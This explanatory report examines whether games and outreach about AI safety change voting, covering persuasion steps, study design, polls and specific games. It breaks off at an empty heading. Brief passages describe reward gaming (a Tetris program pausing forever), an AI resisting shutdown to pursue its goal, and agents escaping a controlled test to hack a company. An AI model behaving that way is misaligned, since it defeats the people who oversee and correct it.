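# Can games and interactive outreach about AI safety change how people vote?

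## The steps between a game and a vote

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including harm from misuse and loss of human control. Campaigners, charities and game designers try to explain these dangers to the public through games, demonstrations, talks and short texts. They hope, in part, that a game will reach people who would never read an essay about AI, help them understand the risk, and lead them to vote at the next election for candidates or ballot measures that address it.

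Nick made the first part of this claim in *A browser game about AI safety* when he released his game: "Sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't." He wanted players to share the game with friends and relatives who had heard of AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) but did not see why it matters.

*Humans vs AGI* is a more ambitious proposal, posted by a game designer seeking money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. In this strategy game, humans and AI would compete for survival and control by developing technologies, managing resources and conducting diplomacy. One designer-programmer and one artist would finish it within 18 months. The main goal is to raise awareness of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. The designer also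 expects players to think hard about how people could stay in control. He or she cites a figure of 3.5 billion people who play games and treats the number of players as the best measure of success, but acknowledges that whether a game spreads depends partly on luck.

Several steps separate awareness of AI safety from a vote. In an essay on public outreach about AI, Noah C. Wilson argues that governments act when the public presses them, so AI safety needs a mass movement. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* lists voting, along with letters and petitions, as a way for citizens to put that pressure on politicians. No known study follows people from playing an AI safety game to casting a vote, so the evidence comes from separate studies of individual steps.

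### The risks and the proposed rules

Misuse means a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or help design a weapon. Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and nobody can correct or stop it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

The argument for taking loss of control seriously starts from small failures. Developers train a system towards a target they can measure, and the system may hit that target without doing what they intended. In a short text for the public, Wilson describes a Tetris program that paused the game forever just before it lost, and a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect the same rewards instead of racing. Wilson then points out that having more computing power and staying switched on would help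 with almost any goal. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal might therefore resist shutdown even if it had nothing like a wish to live. People disagree about how well the small failures predict loss of control.

Competition between developers makes both dangers harder to manage. A company that spends an extra six months on safety may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, so each company has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to go slower. Nick built his game around this problem. A player who develops AI too slowly loses resources to a competing laboratory, but if a player builds too fast without alignment, everyone loses.

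The main proposals for regulation differ in what they require of developers. Testing rules would require developers to check a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Audit rules would let outsiders inspect a developer's work and safety precautions. Liability rules would make developers pay for harm their systems cause. Limits on development would forbid companies to build systems above some level of capability, either permanently or until they meet set conditions. The proposals also differ in who would be in charge. The options in the browser game *AI Governance Strategy Builder* include self-governance, an independent national regulator, an international agency that enforces standards, and a global moratorium. A voter can easily favour audits but reject a moratorium, so "support for AI regulation" is vague unless a survey specifies the rule.

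### Seven steps and one voter

Between the release of a game and a changed vote lie seven steps:

1. Reach: people start the game.
2. Completion: they play far enough to meet the ideas the designer wanted to convey.
3. Understanding: they gain correct knowledge of how AI systems, their risks and the proposed rules work, as a test shows it. A player's own feeling of having learned something does not count.
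4. Concern: they say that they are more worried than before.
5. Policy support: they approve of a particular rule or law when a survey asks about it.
6. Salience: the issue gains weight for them compared with other issues.
7. Vote choice: they vote for a different candidate, or a different side of a ballot measure, than they would have done otherwise.

Ruth, an invented voter, lives in a closely fought congressional district, and her nephew sends her a link to a game about an AI company. She may never click on it, or she may find the opening minutes confusing and close the window. If she plays to the end, she may remember a joke and an explosion but be unable to say what an audit is. She may learn how a race between companies could go wrong but decide that the companies will sort it out. She may become worried but distrust the government too much to want a new law. She may tell a pollster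 that she supports mandatory testing, then choose her candidate on the price of housing. If AI does matter to her on election day, both candidates may hold the same position on it, or she may already have been planning to vote for the one who favours testing, in which case every earlier step succeeded but the game did not change her vote.

A game can lose much of its effect in the first steps of the sequence. *How my view on using games for EA has changed* is a developer's account of a game meant to spread the ideas of effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. After a year of work, about a thousand players had played its main part. Reviewers praised the game's depth, but in ten follow-up interviews none of them reported any change in thinking or behaviour. The game was not about AI and ten interviews are few, but the case shows that good reviews are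 weak evidence that a game achieves any of the later steps.

Tests of understanding vary in what they require people to know. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions on an article about catastrophic AI risks. One is about the meaning of "goal drift", which is when a system's objectives gradually move away from their original purpose. Another is about what happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was posting offensive tweets within a day of its release in 2016. A reader could answer the Tay question from memory without knowing why an AI system's goals might drift. The goal drift question is more useful for a voter judging a proposed law, and a question about what the law would do would be better still.

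A game can make players more worried about AI without improving their understanding of it. Nick made his game's interface misbehave as the player's AI grows stronger, because he wanted misaligned AI to feel "real and a little unsettling", but a player might come away uneasy and unable to explain the danger. Worry also doesn't reliably lead people to support action. *Public Communication Campaigns* (Rice and Atkin, 2009) describes a theory that people respond to a frightening message by dealing with the danger if they believe they can do something about it. Otherwise, they tend to manage their fear instead, often through denial. A game in which almost every path ends in catastrophe risks provoking this second response.

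On salience, Wilson thinks AI safety has public support but is not a priority. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a campaign page by AIGSI × AISGF, says that explaining the problem to the public "makes the threat salient". That is a prediction about the sixth step, and it needs its own evidence. Exit polls, such as those for the US midterm elections of November 2026, can show which issues voters say mattered to them, but not whether a game or anything else made those issues matter.

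Communication researchers have long divided persuasion into steps like these. Rice and Atkin list 13 that the psychologist William McGuire proposed, from exposure and attention through comprehension and attitude change to action and, finally, encouraging others to act. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* summarises a twelve-step version in which each step depends on success at all the earlier ones. If half of the people at each step between the game and the vote went on to the next, one in 64 of those who started the game would change their vote. Half is only an illustrative figure, and the real fractions could be far lower or, for some groups, higher.

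People do not always take the steps in order, however, and Rice and Atkin themselves call McGuire's stages only "possibly sequential". *Marketing communication hierarchy effects* describes two other orders. In one, a person acts first, then adjusts their attitude to fit, and learns about the matter last. In the other, people who care little about a choice act on slight awareness and form a conviction afterwards. Ruth might vote for a candidate because of her party and pick up the candidate's view of AI later. *Implications of mass communication theory for asymmetric public relations evaluation* criticises "domino" models, in which each effect triggers the next, as too simplistic. These objections weaken the sequence as a description of how everyone thinks, but they do less to help the campaigners' claim. That claim is that games change votes by improving understanding, so it still needs evidence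 that players understand more and that this changes how they vote.

### What a study can show

A pre/post study questions the same people before and after an activity, often with no comparison group. It is cheap and can show that answers changed, but it is much worse at showing why. Wuensch (2022), in *The Pretest-Posttest Design With No Control Group*, notes that the methodologists Campbell and Stanley called this design "pre-experimental" in 1963 because its problems are so serious. A frightening news story between the two questionnaires may change people's answers. People may also answer the second questionnaire with less care because they have seen it before, a problem that *One-Group Designs* illustrates with a survey of attitudes to illegal drugs. And people who gave extreme answers the first time tend to give milder ones the next, whatever happened in between. The textbook chapter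 *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review of depression treatments in which patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 10 to 15% before receiving any treatment, which would have looked like an effect of the therapy in a pre/post study.

Self-selection distorts results when the people who choose to take part differ from those who do not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees at an event at Harvard University. Those who go to a discussion of whether AI could end humanity are probably more curious about the question than the average voter. They may be easier to persuade, or they may already be mostly persuaded. The same distortion occurs when some participants skip the second questionnaire, because bored or annoyed people are the most likely to leave.

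A randomized trial deals with many of these problems by assigning people by chance to an activity or a comparison group. Suppose 500 people play an AI safety game and 500 play an unrelated puzzle, and average concern in both groups starts at 50 out of 100. News of an AI accident then raises concern in both groups, and a week later the average is 58 among the AI game's players and 55 among the puzzle players. A pre/post study of the AI game's players alone would show a rise of eight points, but comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of three points for the game.

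A randomized trial can miss the reason Nick thinks games reach people when essays don't, which is that his friends will start a game but not an essay. If a researcher randomly assigns people to a game or an essay with the same content and pays both groups to finish, the payment removes that advantage. A fair test must also measure how many people take up each one when nobody pays them. A trial that ends with a questionnaire the same afternoon can't show whether any effect lasts until an election, and a question about policy support doesn't measure how people vote. Because the ballot is secret, a researcher who wants to reach the seventh step must either rely on what people say they did or randomly assign whole areas and compare the published results.

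Survey results can also reflect demand effects, which occur when people change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants to hear. Wilson's pilot study shows how this can happen even with random assignment. He randomly assigned 100 people in the United States to read one of four short texts on AI risk. Twenty were friends and relatives, and 80 were recruited through the survey platform Prolific. After about three minutes with the text, participants rated how it had affected their concern and their support for federal regulation. Of the participants, 79% reported that their concern had increased, and about 80% reported that their support had increased.

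Every participant had just read a case for worry and then answered a question about whether it had worked. No group read an unrelated text, so the trial could only compare the four texts with one another. It found no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.179 for concern and 0.400 for regulation). Wilson also reports an effect size for concern (Cohen's f = 0.228) and interprets it as a moderate impact of the reading, but it measures how much the four groups differed from each other, not how much reading changed anyone's concern. His conclusion that short texts are definitely effective goes beyond what the design can show. A stronger trial would add a group that reads an unrelated text, ask all participants how concerned they are now, and ask them again some weeks later in a survey with no visible link to the first.

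### Informing and persuading

Informing voters means giving them more accurate knowledge, while persuading them means moving them towards a particular opinion or choice. Rice and Atkin treat awareness, education and persuasion as separate objectives that a campaign should choose between before it begins. A game can achieve one of these objectives without achieving another.

*Using Games to Learn How Large Language Models Work* (2026) presents two games about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text. The games are meant to give people an accurate picture of these systems, partly so that they can make informed decisions about regulation, and to counter misleading accounts that treat AI as human. Two people could learn everything the games teach and still vote in opposite directions. Some players might even become less worried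 about AI. Wilson often heard the objection that AI is just a machine without desires, so it would have no reason to turn against anyone. Players who have just learned not to think of a chatbot as a person could find that objection more convincing, unless the game also explains how a system without desires can pursue a harmful goal.

Campaigners disagree about whether informing people or persuading them matters more. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, while most policy organisations behave as though persuasion were the main obstacle. Wilson's conversations with friends and family gave him a similar impression, that people are sceptical because they don't know the risks. If they are right, a game that only informs could do much of what is needed. But a correct answer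 in a quiz would not resolve Ruth's distrust of government or her worry about housing, which are matters of judgement and priority.

A game can also persuade without informing, because its designer writes the rules that decide who wins. *When bots go bad*, a small browser game by ip36, lets the player develop an AI model and choose laws drawn from the suggestions of two research organisations. The game then jumps to the year 2100 and shows how useful the AI was and how likely it is to cause a major catastrophe. The player chooses the laws, but the designer wrote the formula that turns them into a probability of catastrophe, and no one knows the true formula. A player who works out which laws produce a good score has learned the designer's formula. To find out whether such a game informs players, a researcher would have to ask them about things that are true outside it, such as what a safety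 audit involves, and count agreement with the game's forecast for 2100 as persuasion.

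## What the public knows and thinks about AI safety

How much a game can change players' knowledge and opinions about AI depends on what they already know and think. Pollsters have measured opinions about AI far more often than knowledge of it. People can have firm views on whether the government should regulate AI and still misunderstand what a chatbot does.

### Tested knowledge

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. In that survey, 48% said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% said "a little". These answers are self-reported, and people do much worse when their knowledge is tested.

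The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research tested 2,301 US adults in August 2025 and published the data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, found that 86% knew chatbots answer questions by writing text. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down the rules. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, only 28% correctly said that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a person in the background writes the reply. With four options, random guessing would have scored 25%. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people how it works.

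These mistakes matter for AI safety because someone who believes that programmers wrote an AI system's rules will probably expect them to fix any misbehavior by finding the bad rule and deleting it. A game could correct that belief, and a researcher could check whether it had by asking players one question.

People also struggle with easier tests. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants had to pick out an AI application (face recognition), a company that develops AI (Anthropic) and a feared consequence of AI (deepfakes, which are convincing synthetic videos). The wrong answers included an electric pencil sharpener and the reversal of Earth's magnetic poles. About 23% of participants got all three right. Some of the others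 were probably not reading closely, since 39% of the sample failed a separate attention check.

There appear to be no tests of whether people know what an actual AI law or bill would do. The closest is a Pew test from May 2023, reported by IT-Online, in which 5,101 US adults answered nine questions on digital topics, including AI and federal online privacy law. The median score was five. That test can't show whether voters in 2026 know what a safety audit involves, or whether they know if a bill before Congress would require one. So when most people tell pollsters they want AI regulated, we don't know how many of them could describe even one proposed rule.

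People may also know the name of a risk without noticing it in practice. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people between November 2024 and February 2025, nearly all of them students and most studying computer or data science in the United States. Respondents rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also rated how risky ten uses of AI were, described without naming the risks. The average rating was 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the uses (3.10 elsewhere in the paper). Privacy, for example, scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits scored 3.14. The gap for bias in hiring was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.068).

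Yu and colleagues conclude that students' knowledge of risks does not fully carry over to realistic cases. But both scales measure concern, which has no right answer, and a student can worry about privacy in general while thinking, perhaps correctly, that a smart-home assistant is a mild example. Asking students to write down what could go wrong in each scenario, and scoring their answers, would test recognition better. Game designers need that kind of test because a player might learn to spot a reckless race between companies in a game and then miss one in the news.

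### Concern

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (*ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet). They found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In February, Pew Research Center had offered "not sure" as a fourth answer, and 16% chose it, but 63% still said "too quickly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

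In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some 39% called AI's effect on society negative, and 11% called it positive. The negative share was up from 36% in August, but a three-point change could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

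People worry more about misuse than about loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from the same autumn, people rated several dangers separately. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

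Many Americans are both concerned and hopeful about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) covers a survey by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, in which 40% said they were excited about AI, 23% said they were concerned, and 35% said they were both, a group that a survey offering only the first two answers would have missed.

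Voters have become more worried about AI in general. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points in two years. Belief in the most extreme danger has changed less. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the share was roughly the same in August 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and prominent researchers gave public warnings. If a year of such news barely changed the share, a single game may not change it much either.

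### Policy support

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all said "too little". In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

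Fewer people take a side when asked about slowing development. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports a poll of 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In that poll, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or should never build it, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

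Greater concern about AI doesn't always come with stronger support for regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people aged 60 or over. Yet in a later Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 thought it was urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of voters aged 65 or over. The two polls sampled different groups, but a game that alarms young players could easily leave their views on regulation unchanged.

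### Choosing between policy packages

An ordinary poll lets people approve of everything. They can say yes to safety, then to innovation, and never choose between them. A conjoint experiment makes people choose between packages of policies and works out from many choices how much each part of a package matters. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment worked like this:

1. They described regulation by three features with two versions each. Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Its authors were either government authorities or technology firms. It applied at either the national or the international level.
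2. A computer combined the versions at random into two packages and put them side by side. The two packages were never identical.
3. The participant chose one package and rated each from 1 to 7. Each person compared nine pairs: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.
4. For each version of each feature, the researchers calculated how often people chose the packages that contained it.

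The last figure is the marginal mean. For safety, it is the share of packages with safety as their purpose that participants chose. Because the computer mixed the features at random, packages that promoted safety and those that promoted innovation had the same mix of authors and levels on average. A difference between their marginal means therefore reflects the purpose itself.

People chose about 56% of the safety packages and 44% of the innovation packages, a gap of 12 points. They preferred government to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about three points each. The 56% figure understates the preference for safety, because both packages had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. In those pairs, people had to choose on other grounds, and safety packages could win only half the time. To reach 56% overall, safety must have won about 61% of the pairs in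 which it competed directly with innovation.

The gap was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and nine in Brazil. It was three points in India and one in China, and neither result was statistically significant once the researchers weighted the samples to match the population. Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that the preference for safety holds across countries is therefore too strong for India and China. American participants slightly preferred government to technology firms but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

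Conjoint experiments are good at cancelling out careless habits such as favouring the first option. People chose the first package in a pair 55.8% of the time, but each version was equally likely to come first, so this didn't favour any policy. However, nobody had to accept a higher price or a slower service in return for safety, and none of the packages mentioned audits, liability or a moratorium. The harms concerned work, policing and war, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would restrict advanced AI to prevent loss of control.

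### Do people who know more worry more?

Teaching people through a game can win policy support only if knowledge leads to concern and concern leads to support. The evidence on the second link is better. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a nationally representative survey of the United States. People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some systems. People who trusted the government also tended to support these measures more, while those who trusted AI companies tended to support them less. Ruth, who distrusts the government, fits that pattern.

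The seven-country survey only partly supports this. Participants rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28. Those who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity, after Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for age, education and other differences. Without those adjustments, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and supporting regulation was weak, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust in government made no clear difference to support for regulation. This may be due to the questions asked, since Ruth could easily agree that AI requires regulation and still oppose a ban run by officials she distrusts.

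There is much less evidence for the first link, from knowledge to concern. Participants who answered all three of Lundgren and Tallberg's factual questions correctly scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation. But they preferred safety to innovation about as strongly as everyone else, and the paper does not report whether they saw AI as riskier. Bullock and colleagues, who analyze trust and perceived risk, cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which a message about AI replacing jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Knowledge may change how people respond to a warning without itself making them more worried.

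The student study's results were mixed. Computer science students averaged about 4.0 across the named risks, compared with 3.1 among the 23 students from other fields. On the unlabelled scenarios the two groups scored almost the same, at 3.14 and 3.11, and the computer science students were more willing to adopt the technology. Technical training seems to be associated with more concern about AI risks in the abstract and more enthusiasm for AI products. But field of study is only a rough measure of knowledge, and 23 students is a small comparison group.

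Even a strong correlation between knowledge and worry would not show that teaching people about AI makes them worry. Worry might instead lead people to read about AI. Age could also produce the correlation. In the Searchlight data, members of Generation Z were the most likely to know how AI systems learn to write, and in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were the more worried group. Young people might learn the facts at college and worry because they are looking for their first job. If so, teaching the same facts to 60-year-olds would not make them more worried. Separating these explanations requires a randomized trial.

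### How wording moves the answers

Few people have a settled opinion about a bill they have never heard of, so their answers to a poll depend heavily on how the question is worded. Suppose a bill would require developers to test powerful AI systems before release and fine those who don't. One pollster asks Ruth about safety tests that would prevent a catastrophe, and another asks her about fines from a new state agency that could drive small firms out of business. Ruth could support the bill in the first poll and oppose it in the second. If many people answered as she did, each side would have a poll showing that the public agrees with it.

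Real poll questions can also favor one answer in this way. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a July 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. Respondents chose between "taking a careful, controlled approach", by keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving ahead as fast as possible. The careful approach was chosen by 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans, but the mention of terrorists probably made it hard to reject.

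The wording of a question can also change the result without favouring either side. In one poll, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, while in another, 33% of all adults saw a high risk of human extinction. The first question was about whether a disaster was possible and the second about how likely it was, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could say yes to the first and no to the second. Polling registered voters rather than all adults is unlikely to explain a difference of 29 points.

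The question format also affects the results. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to pick one overseer for AI, and 28% picked the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In the later poll, voters judged each option separately. 54% wanted the industry to have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states. A campaigner could report that only a quarter of voters want Congress in charge, or that half want the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility.

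Competition with China shows how far a question's format can change the apparent public mood:

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (The Straits Times) | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safe, 23% ahead |
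| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Cumhuriyet) | The importance of competing with China, rated on its own | 45% called it important |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 (CBS News) | Whether the US must develop AI faster than China | Most said yes |

The CBS News and Reuters/Ipsos polls took place within days of each other. Most people in the CBS News poll also wanted AI development to slow down. They could get both wishes if China slowed down even more, but politicians could cite the same poll to argue for either faster or slower development.

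Question wording can't explain all the support for regulation. Pollsters find similar majorities whether they ask about speed, human control or what the government has done so far, and those majorities include both Republicans and Democrats. Before the experiment in the seven-country survey began, participants answered a neutrally worded question on whether AI requires regulation. Average agreement was above the midpoint in every country, from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. During the experiment, participants read about AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and even the less popular versions of each feature got average ratings above the midpoint. But respondents can agree that AI needs rules without giving anything up, and in the Fathom survey people who wanted stronger oversight were conflicted about how far it should go.

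Broad support for regulation leaves a game little room to increase it. If eight in ten players already think the government should keep AI under human control, a game could win over at most the other two. A game has far more room to teach players how AI systems work and what particular rules would do. Opinions about particular rules are also easier to change, both for the game and for an opponent's advertisement that reaches the same player a week later.

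## How games and demonstrations present AI risk

A game designer can express claims about AI risk as rules, whereas an essayist states them in sentences that a reader can quote and dispute. Players work out how the game's world behaves by acting and seeing how the program responds. If Ruth runs an AI company in a game and loses customers every time she pauses for testing, she will conclude that caution is expensive, although she never reads this on the screen. Ian Bogost, a scholar and designer of games, gave the name "procedural rhetoric" to persuasion through rules and processes rather than through words and pictures alone.

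Commercial games contain such arguments too, whether or not their designers intended them. In Civilization V, a strategy game, the player leads one people from ancient times to the space age. *Cultural Success in Civ V* notes that even a player who leads Carthage can win by persuading other peoples to buy blue jeans and listen to pop music. A commenter in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter, similarly complains about the fixed order in which players discover technologies. The commenter says it encourages players to think the Inca were backward for lacking the wheel, when the Inca had no need of it.

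Universal Paperclips, a browser game that Frank Lantz released in 2017, is the popular forerunner of today's AI safety games. The player is an AI tasked with making paperclips. Each upgrade is a sensible step towards making more of them, and by the end the player has turned all the matter in the universe into paperclips. Players can infer that an AI system doesn't have to hate anyone to be dangerous, because they did the damage themselves while trying to increase their paperclip count.

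### A race with four outcomes

Many AI safety games are built around a race between developers, and players can learn from the rules of the race. Suppose Ruth and her nephew each run an AI laboratory. In every round, each secretly chooses caution or speed. A fast laboratory takes customers from a cautious one, but speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe, in which case both score nothing for the round.

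| Choices | Points without a catastrophe (Ruth / nephew) | Chance of catastrophe | Average points (Ruth / nephew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 50 / 50 | 0% | 50 / 50 |
| Ruth fast, nephew cautious | 80 / 20 | 10% | 72 / 18 |
| Ruth cautious, nephew fast | 20 / 80 | 10% | 18 / 72 |
| Both fast | 50 / 50 | 40% | 30 / 30 |

Each average is the points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so a laboratory that hurries while the other is cautious averages 80 × 0.9 = 72. If her nephew is cautious, Ruth averages 72 by hurrying and 50 by being cautious. If he hurries, she averages 30 by hurrying and 18 by being cautious. Each of them does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and average 30, although both would have averaged 50 if they had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

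A single round might teach Ruth only that her nephew is selfish, but she can learn more over ten. If both hurry every time, they can expect about four catastrophes and 300 points each. If Ruth switches to caution while he keeps hurrying, she does even worse, so one player's good intentions aren't enough. But she can start with caution and then copy whatever he did in the previous round. If he hurries throughout, he can then expect 72 points in the first round and 30 in each of the other nine, a total of 342. If he stays cautious, he gets 500. He could still average 522 by hurrying only in the last round, when Ruth has no chance to respond, and if she expects that, she has a reason to hurry too.

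They could also ask for a regulator. If the regulator caught every violation, a 25-point fine for hurrying would make caution the better choice whatever the other player did, since a fast laboratory facing a cautious one would average 47 points instead of 72. If it caught only half, the fine would average 12.5 points, and hurrying against a cautious rival would again be the better choice, at 59.5.

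In a version with one rule changed, a catastrophe ends the game and erases everyone's points from earlier rounds. If both players hurry every time, their chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. After nine cautious rounds, the nephew has 450 points. Hurrying in the last round would give him an average of 0.9 × (450 + 80) = 477, less than the 500 he gets by staying cautious. Hurrying was tempting even for a sensible player in the original game, but here it is a mistake. Both versions use the same table, and neither contains any evidence about how likely a real catastrophe is.

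### *The Choice Before Us*

Nick's *The Choice Before Us* is a single-player incremental game, meaning that the player builds up resources that make later growth faster. The player starts with a small research laboratory and enters a race when a computer-controlled rival appears. Late in the game, an AI safety framework becomes possible, and the player's actions can support or oppose it. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. By then the world depends on the player's advances in medicine, materials and climate technology, so the pressure to keep going remains. The game steers players towards "Tool AI", meaning systems with limited abilities that help people rather than replace them.

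The rules represent two ideas, that competition puts a careful developer at a disadvantage and that a common rule can relieve the pressure. The rule only works if a rival who breaks it gets caught. In the invented race above, caution was no longer the better choice when the regulator missed half the violations, and real inspectors may find it hard to tell what a company is training inside its own data centres. A player could easily finish the game believing that passing a law is harder than enforcing it. Nick warns that the game is "not a simulation" and that he traded some realism for fun.

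Nick published no measurement of what players learned. The only responses with his announcement are comments from readers of the forum where he posted it, most of whom already know about alignment. One commenter enjoyed realising that they had been unlocking "A", "G" and "I" separately, as ways to level up. This is procedural rhetoric working as intended, because the player had been building AGI while chasing upgrades. Another, after playing for about a minute, expected to be confused at first and found the slowly appearing text annoying. Neither comment shows how the game affects the friends and relatives Nick made it for.

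### Superintelligence in Civilization V

In January 2018, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a mod (an add-on that changes the rules of an existing game) for Civilization V. Shai Shapira developed it, and the researcher Shahar Avin managed the project. The mod introduces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Gizmodo points to the game's very active community of mod makers and players, which gave CSER an audience that already knew the basic rules.

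In the original game, a player can win through science by launching a spaceship. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, a review by someone who played it, explains what replaces the spaceship:

1. The player gathers AI research points from certain buildings, and the first civilization to collect enough of them wins.
2. Every AI research centre on the map, whoever owns it, adds to a shared risk counter.
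3. Safety centres slow the counter down, but players can research AI long before they can research how to make it safe.
4. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everybody loses.

Players can also develop military AI, which gives them an advantage in war but adds to the risk. The Civic Tech Field Guide mentions treaties on AI between civilizations.

The shared counter represents a danger that each country creates for all the others. Suppose there are ten research centres, Ruth owns two, and each adds one point per turn (the real rate may differ). The counter would reach 800 after 80 turns. Closing both of Ruth's centres would delay this by only 20 turns, and she would give up her chance of winning through science. Cutting the risk substantially would require the other civilizations to act too.

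The reviewer hardly felt this tension. On the "prince" difficulty level, the reviewer was too far ahead of the neighbouring civilizations to be tempted by military AI or to need an unsafe number of research centres, and could simply wait for safety centres. At that setting, a player with such a lead learns that the leader of a race has time to be careful. Some people do believe this about AI, but it is very different from the lesson CSER intended.

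The exact threshold also misrepresents the problem. Players can watch the counter and stop at 750, but nobody knows how close the real world is to building a system it can't control. The reviewer thought this hid one of the strongest reasons to start safety research early, but admitted that a long game wouldn't be much fun if it could end without warning. The mod's explanations of AI risk are in the Civilopedia, the game's built-in encyclopedia. The reviewer, who already knew the arguments and considered superintelligence one of the greatest risks to humanity, found them only after finishing, so a player who knows nothing about the subject could easily miss them.

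Avin told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to bring a serious issue to a wider audience and to see how players respond when they can make decisions about AI themselves. Data on their choices would have been useful, but CSER's announcement lists press coverage and no findings about players.

### *Intelligence Rising*

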